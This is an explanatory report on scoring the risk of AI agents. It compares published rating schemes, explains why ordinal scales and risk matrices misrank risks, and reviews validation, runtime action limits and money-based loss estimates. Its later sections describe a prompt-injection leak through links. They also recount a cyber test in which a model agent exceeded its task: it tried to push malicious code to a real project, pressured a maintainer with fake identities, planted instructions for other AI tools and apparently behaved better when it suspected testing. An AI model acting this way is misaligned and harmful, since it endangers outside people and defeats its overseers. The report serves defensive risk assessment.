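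The low tier is hard to reach under these rules. Of the seven sample agents, four are high risk and three are medium. Even a coding tool that only suggests completions is medium risk, because it remembers the current session and may see confidential code.

The payments assistant is high risk, since the scale gives a 3 for action authority to any agent with full authority to execute transactions. But the framework also includes a sample rating of a transaction agent, a type it describes as executing purchases and payments. That agent gets a 1 for action authority, which the scale reserves for agents that can only read or advise. It also gets a 1 for reversibility and for blast radius, and is placed in the medium tier. A team that copied the sample's ratings would put the payments assistant one tier lower than a team that followed the scale.

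*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* leaves external exposure to future versions. It also concedes that its approach may be too restrictive and could discourage useful tools with some high-risk features, but argues that early warnings give developers time to build guardrails. That argument would be more persuasive if guardrails could lower the tier. Most of the twelve dimensions describe what the agent can do, so an excellent filter on the assistant's email would leave it at high risk.

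### Two schemes with other emphases

*AgentRiskBOM*, the proposed inventory record for agents, comes closest to the shorthand. It scores external exposure as a separate component, so closing the assistant's mailbox to strangers should lower the assistant's score. It also takes the riskiest tool into account, so the payment tool would dominate that part of the score no matter how many harmless tools the company added.

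Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a 1-to-10 scale for financial institutions that instead combines autonomy and privilege in one rating. The payments assistant would be near the top, because it can change a live financial system and nobody confirms most of its payments. If it only recommended payments and a clerk made the decision, it would be around 5. The scale is quick to use, but its description of a 10 mentions no amounts, so a €50 limit and a €50,000 limit could get the same rating.

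### Three tenfold changes

A team can test a scheme by changing the agent in ways that should matter and recalculating the score. The table shows the results of this test for the payments assistant, with the chain with one payment per hijack for comparison. Each of the three changes multiplies or divides the yearly loss from attacks by ten.

| Change | Yearly loss from attacks | CBRA | AIVSS | ARC |
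|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €500 | 24 | 6.6 | High |
| Accept email only from verified suppliers | €50 | 24 | 6.2 | High |
| Have a clerk approve every payment and catch 90% of false ones | €50 | 6 to 24 | 6.3 | High |
| Raise the limit to €50,000 | €5,000 | 36 | 6.6 | High |

The AIVSS score for verified suppliers reflects an assumed drop in the base score to 5.0, because an attacker would first have to take over a supplier's mailbox. The CBRA score for the higher limit reflects an assumed rise in impact to 3. The higher limit doesn't change the AIVSS score if the base score stays the same. The ARC tier never changes because the assistant can still execute transactions.

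The schemes still have some use. A high tier in ARC is a good reason to examine the assistant closely, and CBRA correctly identifies its permissions as the main concern. But the company couldn't use any of the three scores to choose between closing the mailbox and hiring a clerk. AIVSS also scores security flaws, so it would normally leave out the assistant's ordinary mistakes.

Before adopting a scheme, a team should check which factors it leaves out and record those separately.

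| Scheme | What it scores | Autonomy | Privilege | Exposure | Guardrails and monitoring | How it combines them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRA | A system | Yes | Permission and impact | No | Only by lowering other ratings | Multiplies four ratings |
| AIVSS 0.8 | One flaw in an agent | One of ten factors | Tools, identity and the base score | Through the base score | A mitigation factor, with logs also under opacity | Adds an uplift to the base score, then multiplies by the mitigation factor |
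| AURA | One action | As a dimension | Through the dimensions the team chooses | Through the action's context | Chosen after scoring | Takes a weighted average |
| ARC | An agent | Yes | Several dimensions, such as action authority | No | Mainly human supervision, under autonomy | Uses the highest rating |
| AgentRiskBOM | An agent | Yes | Riskiest tool and data sensitivity | Yes | As governance weakness | Computes one score from six components |

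## How rating scales produce wrong rankings

The published schemes turn descriptions such as "limited" and "full" into numbers, then add, multiply or average them. This can rank two agents in the wrong order even if every rating is correct.

### Arithmetic on ratings

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) explains the problem using the four types of scale that S. S. Stevens distinguished in 1946.

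| Scale | What the numbers allow | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Telling whether two things are the same | Kinds of fruit |
| Ordinal | Also putting things in order | School grades |
| Interval | Also adding and subtracting | Temperature |
| Ratio | Also multiplying and dividing | Weight |

Ratings such as low, medium and high are ordinal, so their sum or product has no fixed meaning. Krisper points out that nobody would multiply the words "high" and "low", but that doing so looks like ordinary arithmetic once the ratings are written as 3 and 1.

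Suppose a company scores each of two agents by adding up its ratings for autonomy, privilege and exposure. A booking agent rates medium for all three. A backup agent rates high for privilege and low for the other two. The company could number the levels 1, 2 and 3, or 1, 3 and 9. Both numberings keep the levels in order, but the first gives the booking agent the higher score (6 to 5), and the second gives the backup agent the higher score (11 to 9).

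| Agent | Ratings | Total with 1, 2, 3 | Total with 1, 3, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking agent | Medium, medium, medium | 6 | 9 |
| Backup agent | Low, high, low | 5 | 11 |

The company can't choose between the numberings without knowing how much worse "high" is than "medium", and the ratings don't contain that information. The two file-transfer servers that Manadhata and colleagues scored swapped ranks for the same reason.

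The five-step scales for the payments assistant have this problem too. Its ratings of 4, 4 and 5 add up to 13, and the payroll agent's 5, 5 and 1 add up to 11. Krisper lists other ways to number five levels, including 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. With that numbering, the payments assistant gets 32 and the payroll agent 33, which reverses their order. If the numbering starts at 0 instead, the payroll agent's exposure is 0 and so is the product of its ratings, which implies that an agent that pays every salary poses no risk.

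Multiplying ratings doesn't prevent reversals. If low, medium and high are numbered 1, 2 and 3, an agent with two medium ratings (2 × 2 = 4) ranks above one with a high and a low (3 × 1 = 3). If high is numbered 5 instead, the second agent scores 5 and ranks above the first. Ranking agents by their highest rating gives the same order under any numbering that keeps low below medium and medium below high, as long as every factor uses the same numbers, but it treats a high rating for exposure as equal to a high rating for privilege.

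Adding ratings makes sense if each step on any of the scales multiplies the expected loss by the same factor. For example, if each step up in likelihood means ten times the chance and each step up in loss means ten times the money, one more point on either scale multiplies the expected loss by ten. Agents with the same total then have roughly similar expected losses. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, adds three ratings that Krisper describes as logarithmic, meaning they work roughly this way. The payments assistant's scales don't, because the ceiling for privilege rises fiftyfold between ratings 3 and 4, from €100,000 to €5 million, and autonomy has no unit.

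### A reversal that no formula can fix

A ranking can also go wrong before anyone does any arithmetic. Suppose a company sorts its estimates into these bands:

| Rating | Chance of a loss in a year | Size of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | Under €10,000 |
| 2 | 1% to 10% | €10,000 to €1 million |
| 3 | Over 10% | Over €1 million |

A refunds agent has an 11% chance of losing €11,000. It scores 3 × 2 = 6, and its expected loss is 0.11 × €11,000 = €1,210 a year. A treasury agent has a 9% chance of losing €900,000. It scores 2 × 2 = 4, and its expected loss is €81,000. The treasury agent gets the lower score, although its expected loss is 67 times as high. (Both agents are invented.)

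Renumbering the levels can't correct this. The refunds agent has the higher rating for likelihood and the same rating for loss, so no formula that rises with the ratings can put the treasury agent first. The company lost the information it needed when it sorted its estimates into bands. An agent rated 2 on both scales could have an expected loss of anything from €100 (1% of €10,000) to €100,000 (10% of €1 million). Narrower bands reduce the problem but don't remove it. If the company split the middle loss band at €100,000, the treasury agent's loss rating would rise to 3, and both agents would score 6.

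Small changes near the border between two bands also affect the score too much. If the refunds agent's chance of a loss fell from 11% to 9%, its expected loss would fall by 18%, but its score would fall by a third. Some estimates are too uncertain to fit in one band. The payments assistant's chance of a hijack in a year ranged from about 5% to more than 99%, depending on the attacker, so that chance could be rated 2 or 3.

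In Krisper's example, a car that leaks half a litre of oil a week scores 6 on a four-level scale, and a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months scores 4. The car scores higher although it leaks only 26 litres a year and the plane leaks 200. Krisper mistakenly puts the car's leak at about 100 litres a year, which makes the reversal look smaller than it is.

Such reversals are one of 24 problems on Krisper's list, which covers choosing the factors, rating them, combining the ratings, ranking the risks and making decisions. Some of these problems affect every method of risk assessment. A team can overlook a factor whether it works in ratings or in euros, and years may pass before an incident shows whether the assessment was right. Krisper, whose research group was developing a quantitative method, recommends avoiding risk matrices altogether. But a team assessing a new agent may have only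 rough estimates to put into a quantitative method.

### Cox's results on risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid that assigns a risk level to each combination of likelihood and severity. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) reports that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, possibly less than 10%. They can also assign a higher level to the smaller of two risks, and their levels alone are not enough to decide how to divide a budget.

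A grid with only four cells shows why. Suppose risk is frequency times severity, both run from 0 to 1, and the border between low and high is 0.5. The level is low if both are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* goes through the case in which frequency and severity are independent and all values are equally likely. Each cell then holds a quarter of the risks, and random pairs divide as follows:

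- In one pair out of eight, one risk is high and the other low. The matrix ranks these correctly, because no product in the high cell is below 0.25 and none in the low cell is above it.
- In three pairs out of eight, both risks have the same level, so the matrix can't rank them.
- In the remaining half, exactly one risk is medium. The matrix is usually right about these but can be wrong. For instance, 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.30 is high, while 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.43 is only medium.

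The errors come from the shape of the grid. Risks of equal size lie on a downward-sloping curve, but the borders between cells are horizontal and vertical, so the curve must cut through cells.

Cox worked out how to colour a risk matrix so that at least its top and bottom levels are reliable. For a matrix with three rows, three columns and three levels, only one colouring works. The top right cell is high, the left column and bottom row are low, and the other three cells are medium. A risk with the greatest severity and the lowest likelihood must therefore be rated low. That is correct for expected loss, but a company would need a separate rule for such risks if one of them could bankrupt it.

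### Worse than tossing a coin

Cox's most striking result concerns hazards whose frequency and severity are negatively correlated. In the extreme case, frequency equals a constant minus severity. The table applies this case to the same four-cell grid, with a constant of 0.75.

| Severity | Frequency | Level in the matrix | Severity × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | Low | 0.135 |
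| 0.375 | 0.375 | Low | 0.141 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | Medium | 0.090 |

The two risks rated low are both larger than the two rated medium. When two numbers have a fixed sum, their product is larger the closer they are to each other. The matrix puts the risks with closer numbers in the low cell and those with numbers further apart in the medium cells. Whenever it gives two of these risks different levels, it therefore ranks them in the wrong order, while a coin toss would rank them correctly half the time.

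A negative correlation makes the failure possible but not certain, because the result also depends on where the border is. If the constant is 1.25, the balanced risks fall in the high cell and the lopsided ones are still medium, so the matrix ranks them correctly.

In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) looked for the failure in data on 12 infections that blood transfusions can spread. The more severe infections tended to be rarer, with a strong correlation of −0.81. HIV was very severe but affected about one blood donor in a million, while the much milder Epstein-Barr virus affected 90% of donors. The matrix still correctly ranked its medium risk above its low ones. The researchers found medium risks that were smaller than a low one only after they fitted a curve to the data and generated four more points. They concluded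 that Cox's concern was valid but had limited practical scope in this case.

### Whether agents show this correlation

Companies may create a negative correlation by guarding their most privileged agents most closely. A company might have a clerk approve every payment by an agent that can send €1 million, but let an agent that sends reminders run unsupervised. Vatanpour and colleagues expect risk management to have this effect in many fields, because it makes the most serious hazards rarer. In a passage quoted by Wolters Kluwer, Cox also said that negative correlation may be common in practice, but added that matrices can be very useful when the correlation is positive.

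In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, some of the riskier work had low autonomy scores and some had high ones. This evidence for agents is indirect, because neither the risk score nor the autonomy score measures how often harm occurs.

The correlation could also be positive, because attackers have more to gain from an agent that can move money, and a careless owner may give an agent both too many permissions and too few checks. At PocketOS, for instance, the agent could delete production data without anyone confirming it.

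A company can check its own agents by estimating each one's yearly chance of harm and likely loss, then plotting chance against loss. If the agents with the largest losses have the smallest chances of harm, the company should compare expected losses instead of matrix levels. Even rough estimates would have ranked the treasury agent above the refunds agent.

### Correlated terms and attackers who respond

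In the other 2008 paper, Cox objects that the formula threat × vulnerability × consequence ignores correlations among its terms. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, add that such correlations can reverse the formula's rankings.

Two more invented agents show how. Agent A gets six hostile emails every month, each with a 5% chance of hijacking it, so it suffers an average of 6 × 0.05 = 0.3 hijacks a month. Agent B gets ten hostile emails in months when attackers have a new trick, each with an 8% chance of hijacking it. In other months it gets two, which have no chance of working. If the two kinds of month are equally common, the monthly averages are six emails and a 4% chance. Multiplying these gives 0.24 hijacks a month, so Agent B looks safer than Agent A. But Agent B suffers an average of 0.8 hijacks in months with a new trick and none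 in the others, which is 0.4 a month overall, more than Agent A.

The company can avoid this error in the chain by calculating the chance of a hijack per email. Agent B is hijacked 0.8 times per 12 emails, or 6.7% per email, and 6 × 0.067 = 0.4.

Rankings can also be wrong because attackers respond to defences. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who learns the ranking might avoid the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work. The attacker then chooses the third, so the attacks the experts considered most likely never happen.

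The problem remains even if the ranking is secret. In another of the paper's examples, attack B has a 60% chance of success and attack A has 30%, so the defender expects the attacker to choose B and spends the whole budget on stopping it. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A in the 40% of cases where it won't. With the paper's figures, defending only against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the budget saves 576,000.

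An attacker could do this kind of research by testing emails on a private copy of the payments assistant. If none worked, the attacker might try the company's refunds agent instead. So a company that spends its whole budget on the agent with the highest score may only change which agent gets attacked.

The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) nevertheless called threat, vulnerability and consequence a suitable way to break down risk. This fits much of Cox's criticism, because a team can use the three terms to organise its questions without multiplying together its guesses for each one.

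### How far raters disagree

These examples all assume that everyone would give an agent the same ratings. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption for CVSS, which is a system for rating software flaws and the basis for AIVSS. They surveyed 196 people who had used CVSS for an average of 6.5 years, and asked each to rate four flaws.

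One flaw let an attacker store malicious code in a web page, and the code ran whenever someone opened the page. CVSS raters must say whether an attack requires a user to do something. The correct answer here is yes, because the official guidance counts opening the page, but only 58% of participants chose it. Raters must also say whether the damage can spread beyond the component with the flaw. For all five flaws on which the researchers compared answers, about 60% of participants gave one answer and 40% the other. One participant commented, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Another described picking an answer arbitrarily to force the score down to Low.

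Nine months later, 59 of the participants again rated two of the flaws they had rated before, and 68% of these participants changed the severity level of at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 changed.

Participants who used the official documentation while scoring gave more correct answers, but years of experience made no difference. Only 11 had taken the official course for version 3.1, which the study used, and about 30% had never read that version's documentation. Version 4.0, which AIVSS uses, no longer has raters score spreading damage in this form, so they may now disagree less on that point.

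AIVSS did much better in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a payment protocol for agents. Eight people from universities and industry practised on two examples, then answered the CVSS questions and rated the ten agent features for threats to the protocol. The researchers calculated the scores from these answers, and 111 of 120 (92.5%) fell in the same severity band as the original rater's.

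The practice examples may have helped raters agree, and so may the formula. With a base score of 6.0, a one-point disagreement on one agent feature changes the score by only about 0.4 before defences are counted, so raters can disagree about several features and still choose the same band. Their agreement also doesn't show that the band is right, because they all used the same formula.

Other ratings of agents and their use have been less consistent. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), two researchers judged how much each of 20 people had delegated to AI, on a five-level scale. They chose the same level half the time and were never more than one level apart. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts assessed 75 add-on skills for medical research agents and agreed on the rank of only 28.

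Multiplying ratings magnifies one-level differences between raters. The payments assistant's ratings of 4, 4 and 5 give a product of 80. If a second rater chose one level lower for each, the product would be 36. If a third rated autonomy and privilege at 5 instead of 4, it would be 125.

Raters also need to see the same evidence. In *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), language models rated how well developers had engineered 30 agents. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 ratings stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the evidence changed. A company should therefore give all its raters the same inventory of the agent's permissions, inputs and defences before it compares the raters.

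### What ratings can still do

Talbot (2017), in *What's right with risk matrices?*, accepts Cox's criticisms but argues that they matter mainly when people use a matrix in isolation. On this view, a matrix gives only a rough order of priority. A risk in the top ten needs attention, and it hardly matters whether it ranks third or fourth. People should then choose defences by separately comparing costs and benefits. Talbot, who helped build a commercial risk assessment platform, also values matrices for the discussions they prompt.

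This answers the objection that a matrix can't divide a budget, because Talbot doesn't use it for that. It answers the problem of reversed rankings less well, because a company that reviews only the agents scoring 6 or more would examine the refunds agent and never do the cost comparison for the treasury agent.

Talbot also says that multiplying likelihood and consequence ratings would give the same practical priorities as adding them, which isn't always true. Ratings of 1 and 5 have a higher sum than ratings of 2 and 3 (6 against 5) but a lower product (5 against 6).

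To reduce disagreement, Talbot recommends defining each level precisely and describing each risk by its consequence, the asset at risk, the source and the event. For the payments assistant, "an outsider's email makes the assistant pay a false account, and the company loses up to €2.4 million in a day" would be a better description than "prompt injection", which is too vague. Talbot expects independent teams to reach similar rankings if the definitions are good. The AIVSS result supports this, as does the better performance of CVSS users who consulted the documentation.

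OWASP gives a similar warning in AIVSS. The step from 5.0 to 6.0 doesn't represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9.0 to 10.0, so teams should never average scores from different findings. They should also treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, since both are Critical. This keeps people from reading false precision into the scores, but OWASP still considers the difference between 6.8 and 7.2 meaningful because the first is Medium and the second is High. A half-point rating of one agent feature can be enough to move a score across that boundary.

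The advice also comes after AIVSS has added up ten ordinal ratings, in which "partial" counts as 0.5. An agent with ten partial features therefore gets a higher sum than one with four full features (5 against 4). If "partial" counted as 0.3, the order would be reversed (3 against 4). OWASP is also working on decision trees to use alongside the scores. A tree that leads from answers to an action wouldn't need to add ratings, although it would still need boundaries between the answers.

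Using ratings to structure a discussion avoids most of these problems, because nobody has to trust the total. Vatanpour and colleagues recommend that a matrix inform a decision but not determine it. For example, the two assessors who scored the payments assistant at 24 and 54 under the Cloud Security Alliance's scheme disagreed only about criticality and impact. Averaging their scores would give 39, which has no clear meaning. If they compared their ratings instead, they would see that they disagree about whether the company could recover a stolen payment, and someone could call the bank to find out.

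## Checking a score against tests and incidents

Two raters can agree on a score and both be wrong. To show that a score works, someone has to compare it with the harm the agents later caused, or with what attackers could make them do.

### What a validation would involve

A company, or more likely several companies together, would need to:

1. fix the scales and the formula before looking at any results;
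2. have two people rate every agent separately, from the same inventory, without knowing which agents have caused trouble;
3. have a red team (testers who play the attacker) put the same effort into attacking each agent, or record every agent's losses for a year;
4. check how often the agent with the higher score did worse.

In an invented example, the companies rate 200 agents, and ten of those agents lose money during the year. Pairing each of those ten with each of the other 190 gives 1,900 pairs. If the agent that lost money has the higher score in 1,520 pairs, the score ranks 80% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% expected by chance. The companies should then repeat the check with the privilege rating alone. If that rating ranks 79% correctly, the rest of the formula adds almost nothing to the score's accuracy.

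Scores are hard to check mainly because losses are rare. At the same rate, a company with 20 agents would see one loss a year, too few to test a score. Red-team results come faster, but they don't cover an agent's own mistakes, which cause most of the payments assistant's expected loss if each hijack leads to one payment.

CBRA, AIVSS, AURA and ARC illustrate their scores with worked examples but don't validate them against later losses. A team can still take past incidents and score each agent as it was before the incident. This can reveal a factor that a scheme leaves out, but it can't show that the scheme works, because a scheme that rated every agent "high" would also pass.

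### An injection that got around a limit

Ayush Paul's 2026 attack on Claude's chat app, which spelled out a user's name through a series of links, is a useful prompt-injection case because the app already had a defence against such leaks. Using the example scales, an assessor could have rated the app beforehand as follows:

- 5 for autonomy, if Claude could follow links without asking;
- 3 for privilege, because a leak of one person's details is permanent but limited;
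- 4 for exposure, because anyone can publish a web page but Claude has to visit it.

The product is 60 out of 125, compared with 80 for the payments assistant, so the formula would have flagged the app as worth examining.

The residual score depends on how the assessor rated Anthropic's limit on web addresses. An assessor with no test results should rate the limit 1, which leaves the score at 60 if monitoring is also rated 1. An assessor who trusted the design might have rated the limit 4, for a score of 15.

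### A test in which nobody hijacked the agent

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what the most capable AI models can do, including whether they could help with cyberattacks. In July 2026 it asked agents to find protected data in a simulated network. To measure the models' full abilities, it let them use the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. Both choices were standard in its cyber tests.

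According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It used several invented identities to press the maintainer to approve the code. It also planted instructions for other people's AI coding tools. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The ratings below use only what AISI knew before the test.

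| Factor | Situation before the test | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The agent worked over many steps with nobody approving its actions | 5 |
| Privilege | It could attack computers and reach the open internet, but not AISI's other systems | 5 |
| Exposure | AISI's own staff set the task and chose the simulated network | 1 |
| Guardrails | The cyber filters were off and internet access was open | 1 |
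| Monitoring | AISI had general security monitoring but nothing built to watch the test | 1 |

Multiplying the first three ratings gives 25 out of 125, less than a third of the payments assistant's 80. The low exposure rating lowers the score, but the agent attacked without an outsider telling it to. AISI concluded that it did so to complete its task.

The chain puts this harm under the agent's own mistakes, a part that has no term for hostile inputs. An assessor who set exposure to 4 because the agent read web pages would get a product of 100, but for the wrong reason. A team acting on that score might filter the pages for planted instructions, which would not have stopped this agent.

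Other rules also give conflicting results for this set-up. Meta's Rule of Two, which isn't meant to cover an agent's own mistakes, would probably have allowed it, because the agent had no access to sensitive systems or private data. ARC would have put it in the high-risk tier, because people could only watch the agent or shut it off.

The agent's unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI did not receive an alert until 28 July. It isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

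### Why the model matters as much as the set-up

AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their 44 combined.

The nine runs can't support a precise rate because they weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

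Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They ran eight models through the same 100 simulated scenarios and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
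| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

A score based only on the set-up would be the same for all eight. The team therefore needs a measured rate for its own model, but a low rate can be misleading. When GPT-5.5 held back, it mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack where attacking is easier. Newer Claude models often suspected that they were being tested and may have behaved better because of it. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it said that the results of its actions were fabricated.

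Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for testing what it does. In a reconstruction of the July incident, six of the seven models tested often continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked directly, that it would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues added 16 pieces of information to Mythos 5's notes on its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. It still attacked in every run. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs. A team that relies on a written instruction should test it the same way before giving it credit as a guardrail.

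### Rating without hindsight

Anyone who rates the July test today knows how it ended, which makes it easy to give privilege a 5 and monitoring a 1. People rating it at the time might have looked at the sealed-off machines and given privilege a 2, for a product of 10. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and says it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

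Experts still disagree about how careless the set-up was. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American, "You just don't test without monitoring." Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice" in the same article.

To limit hindsight bias, raters should use only documents written before the incident. They should also rate similar agents that caused no trouble, without knowing which agents were involved in incidents. If the trouble-free agents score just as high, a high score for the agent in the incident is weak evidence that the scheme can identify risky agents.

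### Counting risk during a task

Ratings describe an agent before it starts work. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting what the agent does during a task and stepping in when the count gets too high, which the paper calls quantitative risk-based access control. The idea comes from a 2004 report by JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government.

Before the task starts, a language model reads the user's request and turns it into explicit limits. A limit can fix a value (send email only to this address), cap a single action (at most $200 per transfer) or cap a total (at most three emails).

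The model also matches the request to a category of similar past tasks. Records of those tasks are used to set a list of permitted tools and three thresholds: the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change something or contact a third party, and the amount of text processed. By default, each threshold is set so that 95% of harmless past runs stayed within it.

During the task, ordinary software checks every tool call and keeps a separate running total for each quantity. It blocks any call that breaks an explicit limit or uses a tool that isn't on the list. If a call would exceed one of the three thresholds, the software holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider, then raises that threshold by half.

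The thresholds are therefore weaker than the explicit limits. Suppose the payments assistant has always made one payment per email, so its threshold for calls that change something is 1. A hijacked assistant that ignored every request to reconsider could still make 480 payments, because 16 increases of 50% would raise the threshold to 657. An explicit limit of one payment per email would block the second payment.

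The company would have to set that limit itself. RATION takes its explicit limits from a request that it treats as trustworthy, but the assistant's tasks start with emails from outsiders.

Du and colleagues tested RATION on four benchmarks. Each cell shows the result without RATION, then with it.

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attacks |
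|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% → 16.5% | 65.7% → 69.1% | 80.7% → 80.4% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% → 1.4% | 55.1% → 57.3% | 68.3% → 63.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% → 0.0% | 58.2% → 76.9% | 86.0% → 83.6% |
| ASB | 46.8% → 0.0% | 47.5% → 59.0% | 77.8% → 80.0% |

RATION blocked most attacks and only slightly reduced the number of tasks the agent completed. A stricter defence that only filters the agent's tools let through fewer attacks on the DTap benchmark (11.2%), but the agent then completed only 27.3% of its tasks under attack. The main results come from GPT-5.4 on DTap and the older GPT-4.1 on the other three benchmarks. Protection varied by type of work, and 39.4% of attacks still succeeded in DTap's medical tasks.

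The explicit limits provided most of the protection. On AgentDyn, they cut the attack success rate from 53.7% to 9.1%. Adding the list of tools lowered it to 5.9%, and adding the thresholds lowered it to 1.4%. In DTap's telecom tasks, the thresholds stopped no further attacks.

Attackers who adapted to RATION succeeded in up to 15.7% of attempts on the telecom tasks, compared with 6.4% for fixed attacks. They mostly succeeded by changing tool descriptions, which RATION treats as trusted. Restoring the original descriptions before each run cut their success rate to 1.2%.

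RATION can also limit harm that no attacker caused. In one test, an agent was asked for a page that was missing. It took unsafe steps, such as probing addresses nobody had mentioned, in 83.3% of runs without defences and in none with RATION. Such limits would be relevant to the July incident, in which creating accounts and messaging strangers were not part of the task.

But a count of actions doesn't estimate loss. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's production data with one call, which RATION's thresholds would count the same as a call that sends a reminder. The company has to add limits for the actions that matter most.

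### Loss scenarios in money

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for estimating losses in money. An analyst describes one scenario, estimates how many times a year it will happen, and multiplies that by the cost of each event.

The FAIR Institute's *Risk-Based Approach to Leveraging Agents* applies this to an agent that scans 500 suppliers a day for security problems and emails them its findings. One scan in 200 leads to a harmful email, such as one that reads like blackmail, and each harmful email costs $50,000 to $250,000. The institute calculates 2.5 harmful emails a week and a yearly loss of $6 million to $12 million.

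But 500 scans divided by 200 is 2.5 harmful emails a day, or about 900 a year. Even at $50,000 each, they would cost about $46 million a year. That seems far too much for such an agent, so the error rate or the cost per email is probably too high as well. The example still shows an advantage of FAIR over a single score such as 7 out of 10, because a reader can check each figure and see which one to question.

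The institute then has a person approve each email and clears the agent's context between reading web pages and writing to suppliers. It estimates that this cuts the yearly loss from $12 million to less than $50,000. The controls would have to prevent more than 99.5% of the loss, and the institute gives no test results to support that. In experiments, people approving an agent's actions have caught far less, so a careful analyst would recalculate the loss assuming the reviewer misses half of the harmful emails.

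### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers in the nuclear and aerospace industries use probabilistic risk assessment to trace how one failure could lead to another and estimate how likely each step is. They can work forwards from a failure to build an event tree, or backwards from a disaster to build a fault tree.

PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* adapts the method to harm that general-purpose AI could do to society. Assessors go through a list of the system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting. For each item, they ask what harm it could make possible, write scenarios, and choose levels of severity and likelihood. A report card then shows the highest risk in each group.

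This approach could have picked up the July incident beforehand, because it starts from what the system can do and doesn't require an attacker. A model that can write malicious code and has open internet access suggests an event tree with these steps:

1. The agent decides to target someone outside the test.
2. It gets an account on a code-sharing site.
3. A maintainer accepts its code.
4. Other people install the code.

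In July the sequence ended at the third step because the maintainer happened to be careful, but the maintainer was a stranger and AISI could not have relied on that care.

The framework can't supply the probabilities, however. Assessors judge the levels, with help from reference examples, written reasons and methods for combining several experts' opinions. If they choose levels without estimating a frequency, they have the same problems as other users of ordinal scales. The workbook, released in November 2024, is an alpha version. The framework is also broader than a company needs for one payments assistant, but the company can use event trees without the rest.

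### Missing base rates and attackers who adapt

All these methods need an estimate of how often something goes wrong, and nobody has a reliable base rate for new kinds of failure. Kovrr suggests borrowing one from a similar, older problem. For example, attackers have stolen passwords for decades, so insurers and security firms have data that could apply to stolen agent credentials. No such data exists for poisoned memories or hijacked goals, so Kovrr recommends noting which figures are borrowed and which are judgments.

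Even counting known incidents is hard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts, a rate of one in 47,000. The search had missed some transcripts in which the model had internet access, and one of these contained the fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, which puts the rate for the four cases at about one in 120 million.

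The two rates differ by a factor of about 2,500, and neither applies directly to a company's agent. The larger set included many transcripts from work other than cyber tests. The company would need the rate for agents with similar access and tasks.

A base rate also describes past behaviour. Attackers respond to new defences, so last year's frequency can be wrong as soon as the company acts on it. The July incident suggests that a similar problem can arise without attackers, because a more capable model may find routes that earlier models never tried.

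### Reporting a range

The company can deal with part of this uncertainty by calculating the payments assistant's chain with low, central and high values. The table holds the other terms at 50 hostile emails a year, a 0.2 chance that the guardrails miss one, and a 0.5 chance that the company can't reverse a payment.

| Chance that one email hijacks the assistant | Yearly loss, one payment per hijack | Yearly loss, capped at €100,000 a day | Yearly loss, full day without a cap |
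|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | €25 | €500 | €12,000 |
| 2% | €500 | €10,000 | €240,000 |
| 10% | €2,500 | €50,000 | €1.2 million |

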